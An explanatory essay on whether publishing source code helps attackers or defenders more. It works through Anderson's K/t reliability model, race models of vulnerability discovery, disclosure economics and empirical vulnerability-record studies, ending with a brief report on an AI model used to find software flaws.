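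Public source code also makes it easy for attackers to see which parts are new, and experienced testers know that most flaws are in new code. In theory, this is one more reason why searching without the source is harder, so $\lambda$ already covers it. In practice, knowing which code is new helps attackers whenever they search it before the defenders do.

Faulty repairs matter less. If fixing 100 flaws introduces 15 new ones, Brady and colleagues' bound on the failure rate rises by only about 18%, and the failure rate still falls in proportion to $1/t$.

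### Flaws with a common cause

If flaws are independent, people who find one learn nothing about where to look for the next. But programmers repeat their mistakes, and many functions of a product may depend on one faulty design.

When Anderson wrote, banks had been using special cryptographic processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years. The designs were obscure, and although some manufacturers put their manuals online, few people outside the payment industry took an interest. In late 2000 researchers published the first attacks, and others soon found many more. Anderson, who had published some of the attacks himself, judged that they had made the technology "largely ineffective".

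By the formula, equipment that had been in use for 20 years should have been very reliable. Those years of use had exposed ordinary faults, but hardly anyone had looked for attacks, so the $t$ that mattered for security was tiny. Once attacks were published, people knew where to look, which raised the chance of finding many related flaws at the same time. Secrecy may have delayed the first attack, but banks had already depended on the design for two decades when it came.

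Flaws with a common cause help attackers if each needs its own slow repair, but they can help defenders if a single measure removes them all. In the early 2000s most reported vulnerabilities in operating systems were stack overflows, in which a program copies more data into an area of memory than it can hold, and the excess overwrites information that controls what the program does next. The common cause probably helped attackers at first, because they could write a tool to bombard a system with oversized inputs and watch what happened. Defenders then built tools that search source code for the mistake and compilers that insert checks against overflows, and Microsoft trained its programmers to avoid it.

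### Where testers look and how hard they try

Random testing means that testers run a program in the same way as the people who later use or attack it. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calculated what happens when testing and later use differ. His simplest example is a program that always runs one ten-line block of code and then one of two ten-line branches. If testers take one branch 99% of the time and users later take both equally often, the worst-case failure rate rises about 17-fold. If an attacker always takes the neglected branch, the rise is almost 34-fold by the same formula. If testers divide their effort evenly between the branches, the worst-case failure rate stays the same however people use the program later.

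Every tester neglects something, so a program that seems reliable after one person has tested it thoroughly often fails as soon as someone else tries it. Brady and colleagues conclude that several people should test in parallel. Open projects benefit if publishing the code attracts people with different skills and equipment, though a large commercial beta test also brings in varied users.

Some code attracts few volunteer testers, because testing is dull and volunteers mostly want to fix the failures that annoy them. Anderson doubted that they would ever examine Linux's smartcard drivers as closely as a hostile government might. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler is more hopeful and argues that a large enough community will include somebody willing to do almost any job. Companies have a similar problem, because they tend to give the dull parts of a program, where security failures often happen,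 to their least experienced programmers.

Effort matters as well as coverage. According to Anderson, evaluators paid by the vendor find far fewer flaws than competitors and ambitious research students do once the product is on sale. In the early 1990s, for example, students in Germany who had no legal way to subscribe to the broadcaster Sky-TV put a great deal of energy into breaking the scrambling on its *Star Trek* channel. In such cases, an hour of friendly testing finds fewer flaws than an hour of attack, which helps attackers against open and closed systems alike.

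The difficulty factor $\lambda$ may also differ between attackers and testers. Attackers skilled at reverse-engineering compiled code are hindered less by not having the source than a typical beta tester is. If working without the source makes the search five times harder for testers but only twice as hard for attackers, a closed system fails two and a half times as often as an open one with the same $K$ and $t$. Outsiders who understand a flaw in compiled code may still find it hard to repair. Secrecy helps a vendor whose own staff do most of the testing, because they have the source and attackers do not.

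### Who writes the code and who reports the flaws

Open-source projects might start with a lower $K$ because programmers may take more care over public code. The projects also attract graduate students, who mostly come from the top quarter of their classes, while commercial deadlines make even good programmers careless. Anderson gives these as plausible reasons but doesn't measure any of them.

Anderson did try to draw a conclusion from the number of flaws in real systems. Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. He reasoned that the extra use should make both $t$ and the reliability of Windows 10 to 20 times greater. Since Windows "clearly isn't" that much more reliable, he surmised that Linux made up the difference with better code or more effective testing. For instance, Linux users may know how to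 report a problem, while many Windows users just restart the machine.

The yearly counts do not support this inference, because the model predicts that they won't depend on the number of users. If people use a program for $u$ hours a year, then after $y$ years $t=uy$ and

$$\text{flaws found per year}=u\times\frac{K}{uy}=\frac{K}{y}$$

If one system has ten times as many users as another, its users find flaws at a tenth of the rate per hour but put in ten times as many hours. Two systems of similar quality and age should therefore have similar vulnerability counts, and Windows could still have been 10 to 20 times more reliable per hour of use. Anderson may have been right about Linux's programmers and users, but finding fifty vulnerabilities a year in each system is not evidence that he was.

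### Vendors and agencies with reasons to wait

The algebra also leaves out people who know about a flaw and prefer not to fix it. Anderson had long dealt with vendors that kept quiet about flaws and shipped patches only when forced to, for example by television coverage. A patch can embarrass managers who have told customers, or their own bosses, that a product is secure. Anderson and his colleagues once gave a vendor nine months to fix a flaw before they published it, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department to blame. In another case, vendors told customers that the attacks were "not important", so the customers did nothing.

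Vendors also have reasons to ship flawed products. In a market where one firm is likely to end up dominant, releasing early matters more than releasing good code. Anderson sums up Microsoft's approach in the 1990s as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3". At that stage, the company needed to please Windows application developers, and security measures got in their way. These incentives can change. In 2003, after customers had become thoroughly annoyed, Bill Gates halted development until every engineer had taken a course in secure coding, and later versions of Windows had fewer exploitable flaws.

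Closed systems make this kind of behaviour easier. Outsiders can't see or fix a flaw that the vendor knows about but leaves unrepaired. When one company designs a smartcard, a second manufactures it and a third writes its operating system, obscure designs also help each of them to blame the others. Publishing the source code makes a known flaw harder to hide, but it doesn't force anyone to repair it.

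Intelligence agencies have another reason for delay. According to Anderson, the US government prefers researchers to report flaws in some products to the authorities first, so that its agencies can exploit them for a while. Vendors then feel no pressure to ship a patch until outsiders start using the same flaw. Tyler Moore, Allan Friedman and Ariel Procaccia modelled an agency that must both defend its own country's computers and break into others. They concluded that it would stockpile vulnerabilities if it could ignore the harm to everyone else. Stockpiling hurts users of both open and closed systems.

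High prices tempt private researchers too. By 2020 a zero-day exploit for the iPhone could sell for a million dollars or more, and Apple had started offering up to a million for reports of the most serious flaws. Volunteer projects can't match these sums. In 2012 Anderson's group came across a volunteer who had deliberately contributed vulnerable code to WebKit, an open-source browser component, presumably hoping to sell the exploit later. Such a contributor raises $K$ on purpose, and can join an open project more easily than a company.

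### Defenders who leave the work to others

Everyone who uses a program benefits when somebody tests it, so each user is tempted to let others do the work. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian compares this to building city walls. If a wall's strength depends on the builders' total work, the person with the most to gain relative to the burden of working does everything, and the rest do nothing. That person stops when further work would no longer benefit them enough to justify the effort, which is too early for the city as a whole.

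The same reasoning applied to $K/t$ gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose each failure costs every user $v$, and an hour of testing costs $c$. A user who looks only to their own interests stops testing when one more hour would save them less than it costs:

$$\frac{vK}{t^2}=c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{vK}{c}}$$

If $n$ users decided together, they would count everyone's losses, so $v$ would become $nv$ and they would test $\sqrt{n}$ times as long. With 10,000 users acting separately, the program gets a hundredth of the testing that would suit them best and fails a hundred times as often.

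When reliability depends on users' total effort, it grows with the number of users only if some newcomers care more about the program, or can test it more easily, than anyone already there. Varian showed that if all the users are alike, adding more leaves the total effort unchanged. Anderson took some comfort from Varian's analysis, noting that reliability keeps growing with the number of participants, but this holds only under that condition. The "many eyes" argument therefore depends on whether publication attracts unusually keen or skilled people, rather than just more ordinary users. Marcus Ranum's firewall toolkit received little feedback, which fits this pessimistic account, but the development of Linux does not fit it.

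Sometimes the weakest contribution decides the outcome, as when a wall is only as good as its lowest point. One careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability however careful the others are. In this case, more contributors make the system less reliable unless all of them are equally good. Anderson and Moore conclude that a software company should hire more testers and fewer but better programmers. An open project can follow this advice by letting everyone test the code but only a few people change it.

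A vendor can get around free-riding by charging every customer and using the money to pay testers. But customers bear most of the damage from failures, and the vendor will pay for enough testing only if it bears some too. When reliability depends on everyone's total effort, Varian's remedy is to make whoever can improve it most cheaply pay a fine equal to everyone else's losses. A court could more easily fine a company than a scattered group of volunteers, so strict liability would probably improve closed software more than open software.

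### Who gains from each departure

Several departures from Anderson's conditions favour attackers in general and also affect open and closed systems unequally. Attackers have a further advantage when a system has many rare flaws, because they need to find only one, but this is true even when all of the conditions hold.

| Departure from the ideal | Change in the $K/t$ argument | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
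| Few flaws | The failure rate no longer follows $K/t$ | Closed systems early in testing, open systems later |
| Slow repair | Testing counts for only $t/d$ | Attackers, though perhaps less against open systems |
| Slow installation of patches | Old copies keep an old $t$, and attackers can look flaws up | Attackers, probably more against open systems |
| A race to find one flaw | The long-run average does not apply | Closed systems, if the vendor has the source and attackers don't |
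| New code | $K$ grows with each release | Attackers, and whichever kind of system adds code more slowly |
| Flaws with a common cause | One discovery makes many flaws easier to find | Attackers if repairs are slow, defenders if one measure removes the whole class |
| Testers who miss parts of the program | $t$ is small in the neglected parts | Attackers, though less where testers are more varied |
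| Attackers who try harder than testers | An hour of testing is worth less | Attackers |
| Unequal $\lambda$ | The two difficulties no longer cancel | Open systems if attackers cope better without the source, closed systems if the vendor's staff do most of the testing |
| Different programmers and users | $K$ and $t$ differ | Open systems if they attract better ones |
| Vendors who hide flaws | Known flaws remain, so $t$ overstates the progress | Attackers, mainly against closed systems |
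| Agencies that delay fixes | Known flaws remain, so $t$ overstates the progress | The agencies, and any other attacker who finds the same flaw |
| Free-riding | $t$ is too small | Attackers, especially against projects that rely on volunteers |

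## Models in which the attacker needs one flaw and the defender must find them all

Attackers start with a large advantage even if openness helps both sides equally, because they need only one flaw to break in. Several models are based on this imbalance, and in one of them secrecy does protect users.

### A million rare flaws

Anderson gives an extreme case of a system with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker can use any of them, and so finds one after about 1,000 hours. To prevent the attack, the defender has to find that same flaw first. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but has only a 0.1% chance of having found that one.

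The example is older than the equivalence result. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper on the economics of security, Anderson imagined a member of the Irish Republican Army who wants the British Army's list of informers in Belfast. The attacker has a day job and can test Windows 2000 for only 1,000 hours a year. The defender has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year. Anderson wrote that after a year the defender would have found 100,000 flaws, with a 10% chance that the attacker's flaw was among them. Both figures are ten times too high. His starting numbers give about 10,000 flaws and a 1% chance, which makes his point stronger.

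He considered three ways out:

- Perhaps only 1% of the flaws affect security. The attacker then needs 100,000 hours, or a hundred volunteers, which is still far less than the defender needs.
- One measure might remove many flaws together. But if a new compiler eliminated half of them, the attacker's search would only double to 2,000 hours.
- Designers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find every flaw in it. Anderson thought this unlikely to happen soon, because it would make applications harder to write and vendors wanted to please application developers.

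The attacker's advantage depends on the number of flaws. Under the $K/t$ formula, an attacker needs about $t/K$ hours to find a flaw, where $t$ is the number of hours that defenders have already worked. With $K=5$ and 10 million hours of defence, an attacker needs 2 million hours, or 2,000 years at 1,000 hours a year. But if a program has a million flaws, spread evenly over the nine tenfold ranges between flaws that take one hour to find and flaws that take a billion, $K$ is about 48,000 and the attacker needs about 200 hours. Both results are the same whether the system is open to everyone or closed to everyone, so a large advantage for attackers is compatible with the equivalence result.

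Anderson's own version, in which every flaw is equally rare, does conflict with the equivalence result. If working without the source code makes flaws five times harder to find, the attacker needs 5,000 hours instead of 1,000. The defenders also slow down, but this hardly matters because they were finding only a tiny share of the flaws. Secrecy would help until testers had put in about two billion hours. Anderson gives this example a few pages after the equivalence result, but its flaws don't have the wide spread of rates that the result needs.

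### Bandits and sheriffs

Anderson also described an argument for closed systems that he compared to the Wild West. Bandits can gather their forces and attack any bank on the frontier, while the sheriff's men have to defend all of them. Similarly, volunteers may neglect Linux's smartcard drivers, while a hostile government might search them for flaws. The argument presumably favours closed systems because a vendor can order its staff to check code that volunteers find dull.

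Benkler replies that somebody will volunteer for the dull work. Anderson adds an argument from reliability growth theory, that concentrating on one area helps attackers only if they are better than defenders at choosing where to look. If flaws are scattered at random, no area should yield more of them than any other.

This works only if testers have covered the whole program evenly. Where they haven't, an attacker gains by searching the part they skipped, as in Bishop's example of the neglected branch. So the Wild West argument has some force, but it favours closed systems only when paid staff cover what volunteers leave out. In 2001 Anderson had used the Wild West image for information warfare in general, where he thought attack was "simply easier than defense", but he drew no conclusion about secrecy.

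### One try each

In *The Mathematics of Obscurity* (2010), Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch modeled the search for flaws in two versions of the same program, one open and one closed, and asked who would find the flaws first. Their model leaves out how the flaws got there and how long patches take.

They began with a simple model, which they call static, in which everyone gets one try. Suppose that the program has $e$ flaws and that each attacker has probability $p$ of finding any particular one. An attacker finds nothing with probability $1-ep$, so the chance that at least one of $a$ attackers finds something is

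$$P_A=1-(1-ep)^a$$

If there are 3 flaws and each person has a chance $p=0.001$ of finding any given one, 100 attackers have a 26% chance of finding at least one. The defenders succeed only if, between them, they find all three. A team of 1,000 defenders has a 63% chance of finding any given flaw and a 25% chance of finding all three, so it does slightly worse than the attackers with ten times as many people. The gap widens with more flaws. In the slides for their talk, Härtig and colleagues gave an example with 20 flaws, where each person has a 1% chance of finding each flaw. Seven attackers are enough for a 75% chance of success, but it takes 424 defenders to reach the same chance.

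Härtig and colleagues then rejected this model, which they said resembled what many people suggest when asked casually. One problem is that both sides can succeed, or both can fail. In the example with three flaws, there is a 55% chance that the attackers find nothing and the defenders miss at least one flaw, and the model doesn't define who has won in that case. The model also requires the defenders to find every flaw in one go, when they only need to find each flaw before the attackers do.

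### A race for each flaw

Their second model is a race to find one particular flaw. Everyone gets one try per round, which could be a day. Let $\hat p$ be the chance that at least one attacker finds the flaw in a given round, and $\hat q$ the chance that at least one defender does. If both groups find it in the same round, the attackers win. Härtig and colleagues justify this rule by pointing out that defenders still have to test a patch and get users to install it, while an attacker can do harm with an exploit that works on only half the machines.

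In any round, the attackers win with probability $\hat p$ and the defenders win with probability $\hat q(1-\hat p)$. Otherwise nobody finds the flaw and the race continues. The defenders' overall chance of winning is therefore their share of the rounds that produce a winner:

$$P_W=\frac{\hat q(1-\hat p)}{\hat q(1-\hat p)+\hat p}$$

Suppose the attackers have a 1% chance of finding the flaw in each round. If the defenders have a 10% chance per round, they win 91% of races, and if they have a 50% chance, they win 98%. Even if they are certain to find the flaw in the first round, they win only 99%, because they lose if the attackers also find it in that round. The defenders' chance of winning can never exceed $1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the attackers' chance per round, however many defenders there are.

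Defenders have to win every race to keep a program with $e$ flaws secure, so their chance is $P_W^{\,e}$. With 15 flaws, the 91% falls to 24% and the 99% ceiling falls to 86%. Härtig and colleagues call the ceiling a mathematical proof, within their assumptions, that perfect security is impossible unless the software has no flaws or there are no attackers.

However, the ceiling comes from the rounds and the rule about ties. If each round were a tenth as long, everyone would have about a tenth of the chance of finding a flaw in each round, so there would be fewer ties and the ceiling would rise. In one of the paper's cases, it would rise from 69% to 96%. Defenders lose if attackers find a flaw during the time it takes to respond, so a round should be as long as that response time.

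In the model, both sides also start searching at the same time. Real developers usually test a program before anyone can attack it, and with a long enough head start they could get as close to certainty as they liked. Härtig and colleagues suggest a head start as an extension but do not work it out.

### How many defenders an open system needs

Härtig and colleagues applied the race to an imaginary program with a million lines of code, about the size of the Firefox browser. From published error rates, they estimated that it would have about 300 errors, and they treated 5% of these, or 15, as vulnerabilities. They found no good studies of how many attackers such a program has, so they assumed 500.

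In the open version, attackers and defenders have the same chance of finding a flaw. In the closed version, only the defenders have the source code, which divides the attackers' chance by a factor between 2 and 10. This factor is Anderson's $\lambda$, applied only to attackers. The table shows how many defenders the program needs for a 60% or 90% chance of winning all 15 races. The percentages in brackets are each defender's chance of finding a particular flaw in one round.

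| Attackers' difficulty ($\lambda$) | 60% target (0.001%) | 60% target (0.005%) | 90% target (0.001%) | 90% target (0.005%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (closed) | 1,455 | 1,500 | 7,360 | 8,774 |
| 5 (closed) | 2,931 | 3,126 | 15,309 | 24,835 |
| 2 (closed) | 7,501 | 9,023 | 43,869 | Impossible |
| 1 (open) | 15,630 | 26,245 | 124,176 | Impossible |

In the first column, the open version needs about five times as many defenders as the closed version with $\lambda=5$, and almost eleven times as many as with $\lambda=10$. For the "many eyes" argument to hold when secrecy makes the attackers' search five times harder, publishing the code must therefore attract at least five times as many defenders. At the 90% target the open version needs eight times as many, because ties matter more.

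The absolute numbers are much less reliable than the ratios, because the number of attackers is a guess and the 90% target is far stricter than the evidence behind it. Härtig and colleagues chose that target because a study had found that exploits existed before disclosure for 15% of vulnerabilities, but that figure is for each vulnerability, while the target is for winning all 15 races. A defender who wins 85% of races has only a 9% chance of winning 15 in a row, and would need to win 99.3% of races to raise that chance to 90%. If the target were 90% for each flaw, the open version would need about 4,600 defenders instead of 124,176, and the closed version with $\lambda=10$ would need about 450.

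Reducing the number of attackers also helps defenders in this model. Härtig and colleagues mention that programmes that pay for vulnerability reports may turn attackers into defenders, and ask how many would have to switch to change the outcome. By their formula, removing 250 of the 500 attackers cuts the number of defenders the open version needs from 15,630 to 7,501, which helps as much as recruiting about 8,000 defenders.

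These models had no good way to include shared libraries, which are code that many programs use. Someone defending a program usually trusts a library's documentation instead of checking its code, but an attacker who feeds the finished program many odd inputs tests the library too. A popular library may therefore be attacked through every program that uses it, while only its own small team defends it. This is the Wild West problem again, and publishing the library's code solves it only if somebody reads that code.

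### Why the race favours secrecy

Härtig and colleagues concluded that obscurity is an effective deterrent and that the larger number of defenders in an open project does not generally make up for the loss of obscurity. This seems to contradict Anderson. They explain the difference by saying that attackers and defenders passively watch flaws appear in his model but actively search for them in theirs.

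That distinction has little effect on the mathematics, since a constant chance of finding a flaw on each try gives the same survival formula in both models. Who has the source code matters more. Anderson's result concerns systems open to everyone or closed to everyone. In the race, the closed system's defenders all have the source and its attackers don't, and Anderson's formula also makes that arrangement $\lambda$ times more secure.

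The race model's result is nearly the same as Anderson's when both sides are slowed equally. With the source open, 15,630 defenders have a 60% chance of winning every race. If everyone loses access to the source code and becomes five times slower, that chance rises only to 62%, because there are fewer ties. If only the attackers become five times slower, it rises to 90%.

The disagreement is therefore about who finds the flaws in real closed software. Anderson expected that outside testers without the source would soon do most of the testing. Härtig and colleagues left such testers out and treated everyone outside the company as an attacker or a bystander, although they allowed that outsiders' bug reports could make the defenders' search easier. Which assumption is more accurate depends on how many outside testers a product has.

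The two models also measure different things. Anderson's failure rate concerns only the next attack, while the race model gives the chance that attackers never find a flaw before the defender does. That chance can be low even for a program that rarely fails.

Härtig and colleagues did not recommend abandoning open source. Like Anderson, they noted that closed vendors may delay fixes and that commercial deadlines can hurt quality. They added that if a government distrusts a foreign supplier, it can check open code for itself.

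### When disclosure helps each side

The legal scholar Peter Swire asked more broadly when disclosing any security information helps. His 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, begins with two slogans that cannot both be right in every case: "no security through obscurity", from computer security experts, and "loose lips sink ships", from a wartime poster. Swire separated how much disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders, and named each combination.

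| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

An army can identify its own people, tell only them about a weakness and order them to fix it, so publishing the weakness would do little except inform the enemy. Publication helps the defence much more when a software developer has thousands of unknown users, cannot reach them without also reaching attackers, and cannot make them install a fix.

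The open-source box rests on three assumptions: attackers learn little they didn't already know, the design of the defences improves, and the improvements spread to other users. Swire thought secrecy is often more useful than open-source advocates admit, because at least one of these assumptions may fail in practice.

All of this is consistent with the equivalence result. Anderson agrees that source code helps both attackers and defenders, which puts it in the information-sharing box of Swire's table. The table doesn't show which side benefits more, and Anderson's result is that both benefit equally under his conditions.

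In a 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire discussed how long secrecy lasts, using the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first intruder, but anyone who sees the fall will walk around it and can tell others where it is. The owner can restore the surprise by digging new pits in unpredictable places. A hidden camera can stay useful for longer because an intruder may never learn that it was there.

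Most software is more like the pit. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, Swire explained that computer systems often face many attacks, and that attackers learn from each one and communicate with one another. How much they learn is often hard to estimate, as Swire agreed. The security specialist Adam Shostack warned in *Swire on Disclosure*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions, for instance by assuming that a discovery will take attackers weeks.

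The race model's case for secrecy depends on its assumption that attackers learn nothing from one round to the next. Under that assumption, a closed system with $\lambda=10$ keeps its tenfold advantage for as long as the race lasts. But if attackers gradually work out how the program is built and share what they find, $\lambda$ falls towards 1. The vendor then faces attackers who are as effective as they would be against an open system, with only its own staff to defend the program.

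## What bug records and AI bug-finding show about real software

Public databases list vulnerabilities in real products and when each became known. Since the early 2000s, researchers have used these records to test whether flaws in a program get scarcer as people remove them, as the $K/t$ formula predicts, and whether open products have a better record than closed ones. AI models now find far more possible flaws than those early studies had to work with, which affects both the testing effort $t$ and the difficulty factor $\lambda$.

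### Do flaws run out?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla searched ICAT, a US government vulnerability database, for signs that the supply of flaws in software was being depleted. He took programs with at least 20 recorded vulnerabilities and estimated each flaw's age from the release date of the oldest version it affected. He could estimate ages for 1,391 flaws.

Rescorla first examined two closed products (Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1) and two open ones (FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0). For each, he counted the flaws reported in every quarter after its release and fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the counts. Reports rose slightly for Windows NT and fell for the other three, but none of the trends was statistically significant. FreeBSD had only 39 flaws and Red Hat 51, so a gradual decline would have been hard to detect. He then grouped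 flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

When Rescorla pooled all the flaws, the number of reports did fall with age. But this method exaggerates the decline, because a program released in 2000 could not have had a five-year-old flaw by 2003. Even so, the fitted curve implies that it takes about 2.8 years to find half of the remaining flaws. (He gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another.) He concluded that the records were compatible with no depletion of the flaws.

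A steady stream of reports doesn't mean that a program has stopped improving, though. Under the $K/t$ formula, the number of flaws that people find while total testing grows from $t_1$ to $t_2$ is

$$\int_{t_1}^{t_2}\frac{K}{t}\,dt=K\ln\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

Each doubling of total effort therefore uncovers about $0.7K$ flaws, whether it takes a month or a decade. If total effort doubles every two years, the number of flaws found each year stays constant while the failure rate halves over the same two years. Rescorla knew he could not correct for effort, since his only measure of effort was the number of flaws found.

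### Rescorla's case against disclosure

Rescorla used these results to ask what a well-meaning researcher should do after finding a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a patch, attackers learn about the flaw and they break into machines whose owners are slow to install the patch. Call the cost of those break-ins $C_{\text{pub}}$. If the researcher stays silent, there is no harm unless an attacker finds the same flaw. In that case, there is a period of secret attacks, which costs $C_{\text{priv}}$, and then the flaw becomes public anyway. With $p_r$ as the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

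$$p_r\,(C_{\text{priv}}+C_{\text{pub}})>C_{\text{pub}}$$

For example, if secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, disclosure is worthwhile only when the chance of rediscovery is above 80%.

Rescorla reasoned that if flaws aren't running out, there must be so many that nobody is likely to find the same one twice, so $p_r$ is close to zero and disclosure does harm. If flaws are running out slowly, attackers will eventually find any given flaw, but later harm counts for less than harm today. Using his fitted curve and discounting future costs by 3% a year, he calculated that disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker is at least 12% more costly than discovery by a well-meaning researcher. With a 12% discount rate, it must be at least 52% more costly. He thought even a 12% difference unlikely, because secret attacks tend to come to light quickly.

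The first half of this argument assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If they vary as widely as Anderson's model requires, the flaws that people find are mostly the easiest ones left, and others are likely to find them too. With the density $K/\varepsilon$, a flaw found after $t$ hours of total testing has a chance of $s/(t+s)$ of being found again in the next $s$ hours if nobody fixes it, which reaches 50% when total effort has doubled. Rediscovery could therefore be common even if the yearly count stayed flat. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, studied the operating system OpenBSD and favoured disclosure. According to a later summary by Guido Schryen, Ozment found that rediscoveries there were correlated, contrary to Rescorla's assumption.

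Rescorla added in a footnote that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it. A closed-source vendor might hide the fix in a routine update, which an open project generally can't do because anyone can compare its old and new code. He was unsure how well this would work, since attackers were already rumoured to be analysing patches to find the flaws they fixed.

### The record of OpenBSD

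ICAT often omitted old versions of a program from the list of those affected by a flaw, so flaws could look newer than they were. OpenBSD, whose developers prioritize security, offered better data. The developers keep every past change to the source code online, so a researcher can trace a flaw to the version that introduced it.

In *Software Security Growth Modeling*, Ozment (2005) tried to fit seven reliability growth models to 54 months of OpenBSD flaws, from December 1997 to May 2002. None of the models fitted when he counted each flaw separately, which gave 79 flaws. Three fitted when he merged related flaws that people had found together, which reduced the count to 68. The separate count probably violated Anderson's independence condition, because someone who finds one flaw often looks for others like it.

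The best of the three models estimated that people had found 58% of the flaws and would find the next one in about 42 days. But a separate test for trends could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. Ozment called the results inconclusive and suspected that many more people were looking for flaws in 2002 than in 1997, which would hide an improvement.

Ozment and Schechter had more data and got a clearer answer. In *Milk or Wine*, they traced 140 flaws reported in OpenBSD over the seven and a half years to November 2005. Of these, 87 were already in the code when that period began in May 1998. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the decline was statistically significant by the end of the sixth year. But it was slow, and half of the older flaws people eventually reported had lasted at least 2.6 years from the start of the period.

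Of the seven models, only a logarithmic one by the software engineer John Musa passed Ozment and Schechter's tests this time. In this model, people find flaws at a rate of $K/(t_0+t)$, which is the $K/t$ formula with $t_0$ added to account for testing before the records begin. The fitted rate fell from 0.051 flaws a day to 0.024, which implies that $K$ is about 124 and that the earlier testing was equivalent to about 6.7 years at the later pace ($t_0$). That is believable, since OpenBSD grew out of an older system and its developers had audited it thoroughly before 1998.

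This is some of the most direct evidence that vulnerabilities follow Anderson's formula, but it comes from only one system, and the model was the best of seven. Time was also measured in days instead of hours of work, so if people searched harder over the years, the code improved more than the reports suggest.

Newer code had no fewer reported flaws per line than older code. The 1998 version had 5.8 reported flaws per million lines in the four years after its release. Code added in the next seven versions had about 6.2 over the same length of time, and that figure is probably too low because some lines counted as new were old ones in renamed files. Old code made up most of the system throughout, so it continued to contain most of the flaws.

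In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and 263 flaws, and added 1,630 flaws in the web browser Firefox from 2011 to 2020. Both programs became more secure with age, although their developers did not necessarily write safer code than before. Firefox had almost ten times as many flaws per line as OpenBSD, though its flaws lasted less time on average. Both programs are open source, so something other than openness must explain the gap in flaws per line.

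### Comparing open products with closed ones

*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) is the widest comparison in these records, covering 17 well-known products. Schryen used the US National Vulnerability Database, the successor to ICAT, as it stood in January 2009, and checked by hand whether each flaw had a patch. The table pairs some products that do similar jobs.

| Type of product | Closed: published flaws (share unpatched) | Open: published flaws (share unpatched) |
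|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Internet Explorer 7: 74 (66%) | Firefox 2: 167 (20%) |
| Email program | Outlook Express 6: 23 (65%) | Thunderbird 1: 110 (5%) |
| Web server | IIS 5: 83 (48%) | Apache 2: 80 (26%) |
| Office software | Microsoft Office 2003: 99 (4%) | OpenOffice 2: 19 (21%) |
| Operating system | Windows XP: 297 (31%) | Debian 3.1: 207 (14%) |
| Database | Oracle 10g: 63 (13%) | MySQL 5: 33 (24%) |

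Across all the products, the median share of unpatched flaws was 17.6% for open software and 30.4% for closed software. Closed products also had somewhat more severe flaws, but the difference was not statistically significant. Schryen concluded that a vendor's policy matters more than whether its code is open. Microsoft, for example, had patched nearly all the published flaws in Office but only a third of those in Internet Explorer. But with 17 products, the tests could easily have missed a real difference, so the results are weak evidence that open and closed software are equally secure.

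Studies of patching speed mostly favour open source. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* that open-source vendors released patches faster than closed-source ones. They also found that publishing a flaw immediately brought the patch forward by almost 29 days, which goes against Rescorla's advice to keep quiet.

Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in products from Google and other companies, has more recent figures. Linux developers took an average of 25 days to fix the flaws it reported between 2019 and 2021, according to Schoen (2022). Apple took 69 days, Microsoft 83 and Oracle 109, though Oracle's average covers only seven flaws. On phones, the averages were nearly the same, at 70 days for Apple's closed iOS and 72 for two versions of Android, which is largely open source. Schoen warns that the samples are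 small and that vendors may hurry because Project Zero publishes unfixed flaws after a deadline.

Attackers may also be quicker to exploit open products. In Sam Ransbotham's 2010 study of 400 million alerts from the intrusion detection systems of 960 organisations, attacks on open products began about three days sooner than attacks on closed ones, according to LinuxInsider. That is much less than the eight-week difference between Linux's and Microsoft's average repair times, but users also have to install the repairs.

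### Why the counts are hard to read

A program may have few recorded vulnerabilities because it has few flaws or because few people have looked for them. OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the web's traffic, had few on record until 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read a server's memory. The project then received more money and attention, and its vulnerability count rose sharply while the software was getting safer. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) describes how, by the end of 2016, the project had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities and made its code much simpler.

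Developers also decide what goes into the record. A closed vendor can fix a flaw its own staff find and never mention it. Open projects sometimes do the same. In OpenBSD's first versions, the developers fixed many flaws without reporting them, so Ozment began his study with a later version.

Even perfect records would not test the equivalence result directly, because Firefox and Internet Explorer differed in more than who could read the source. They also differed in their code, their users and their owners' policies, and therefore in $K$ and $t$. A fair test would need two copies of one program, one open and one closed, with the same people looking for flaws in both.

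### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders access first, instead of releasing the model publicly. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so the project covered both closed and open software.

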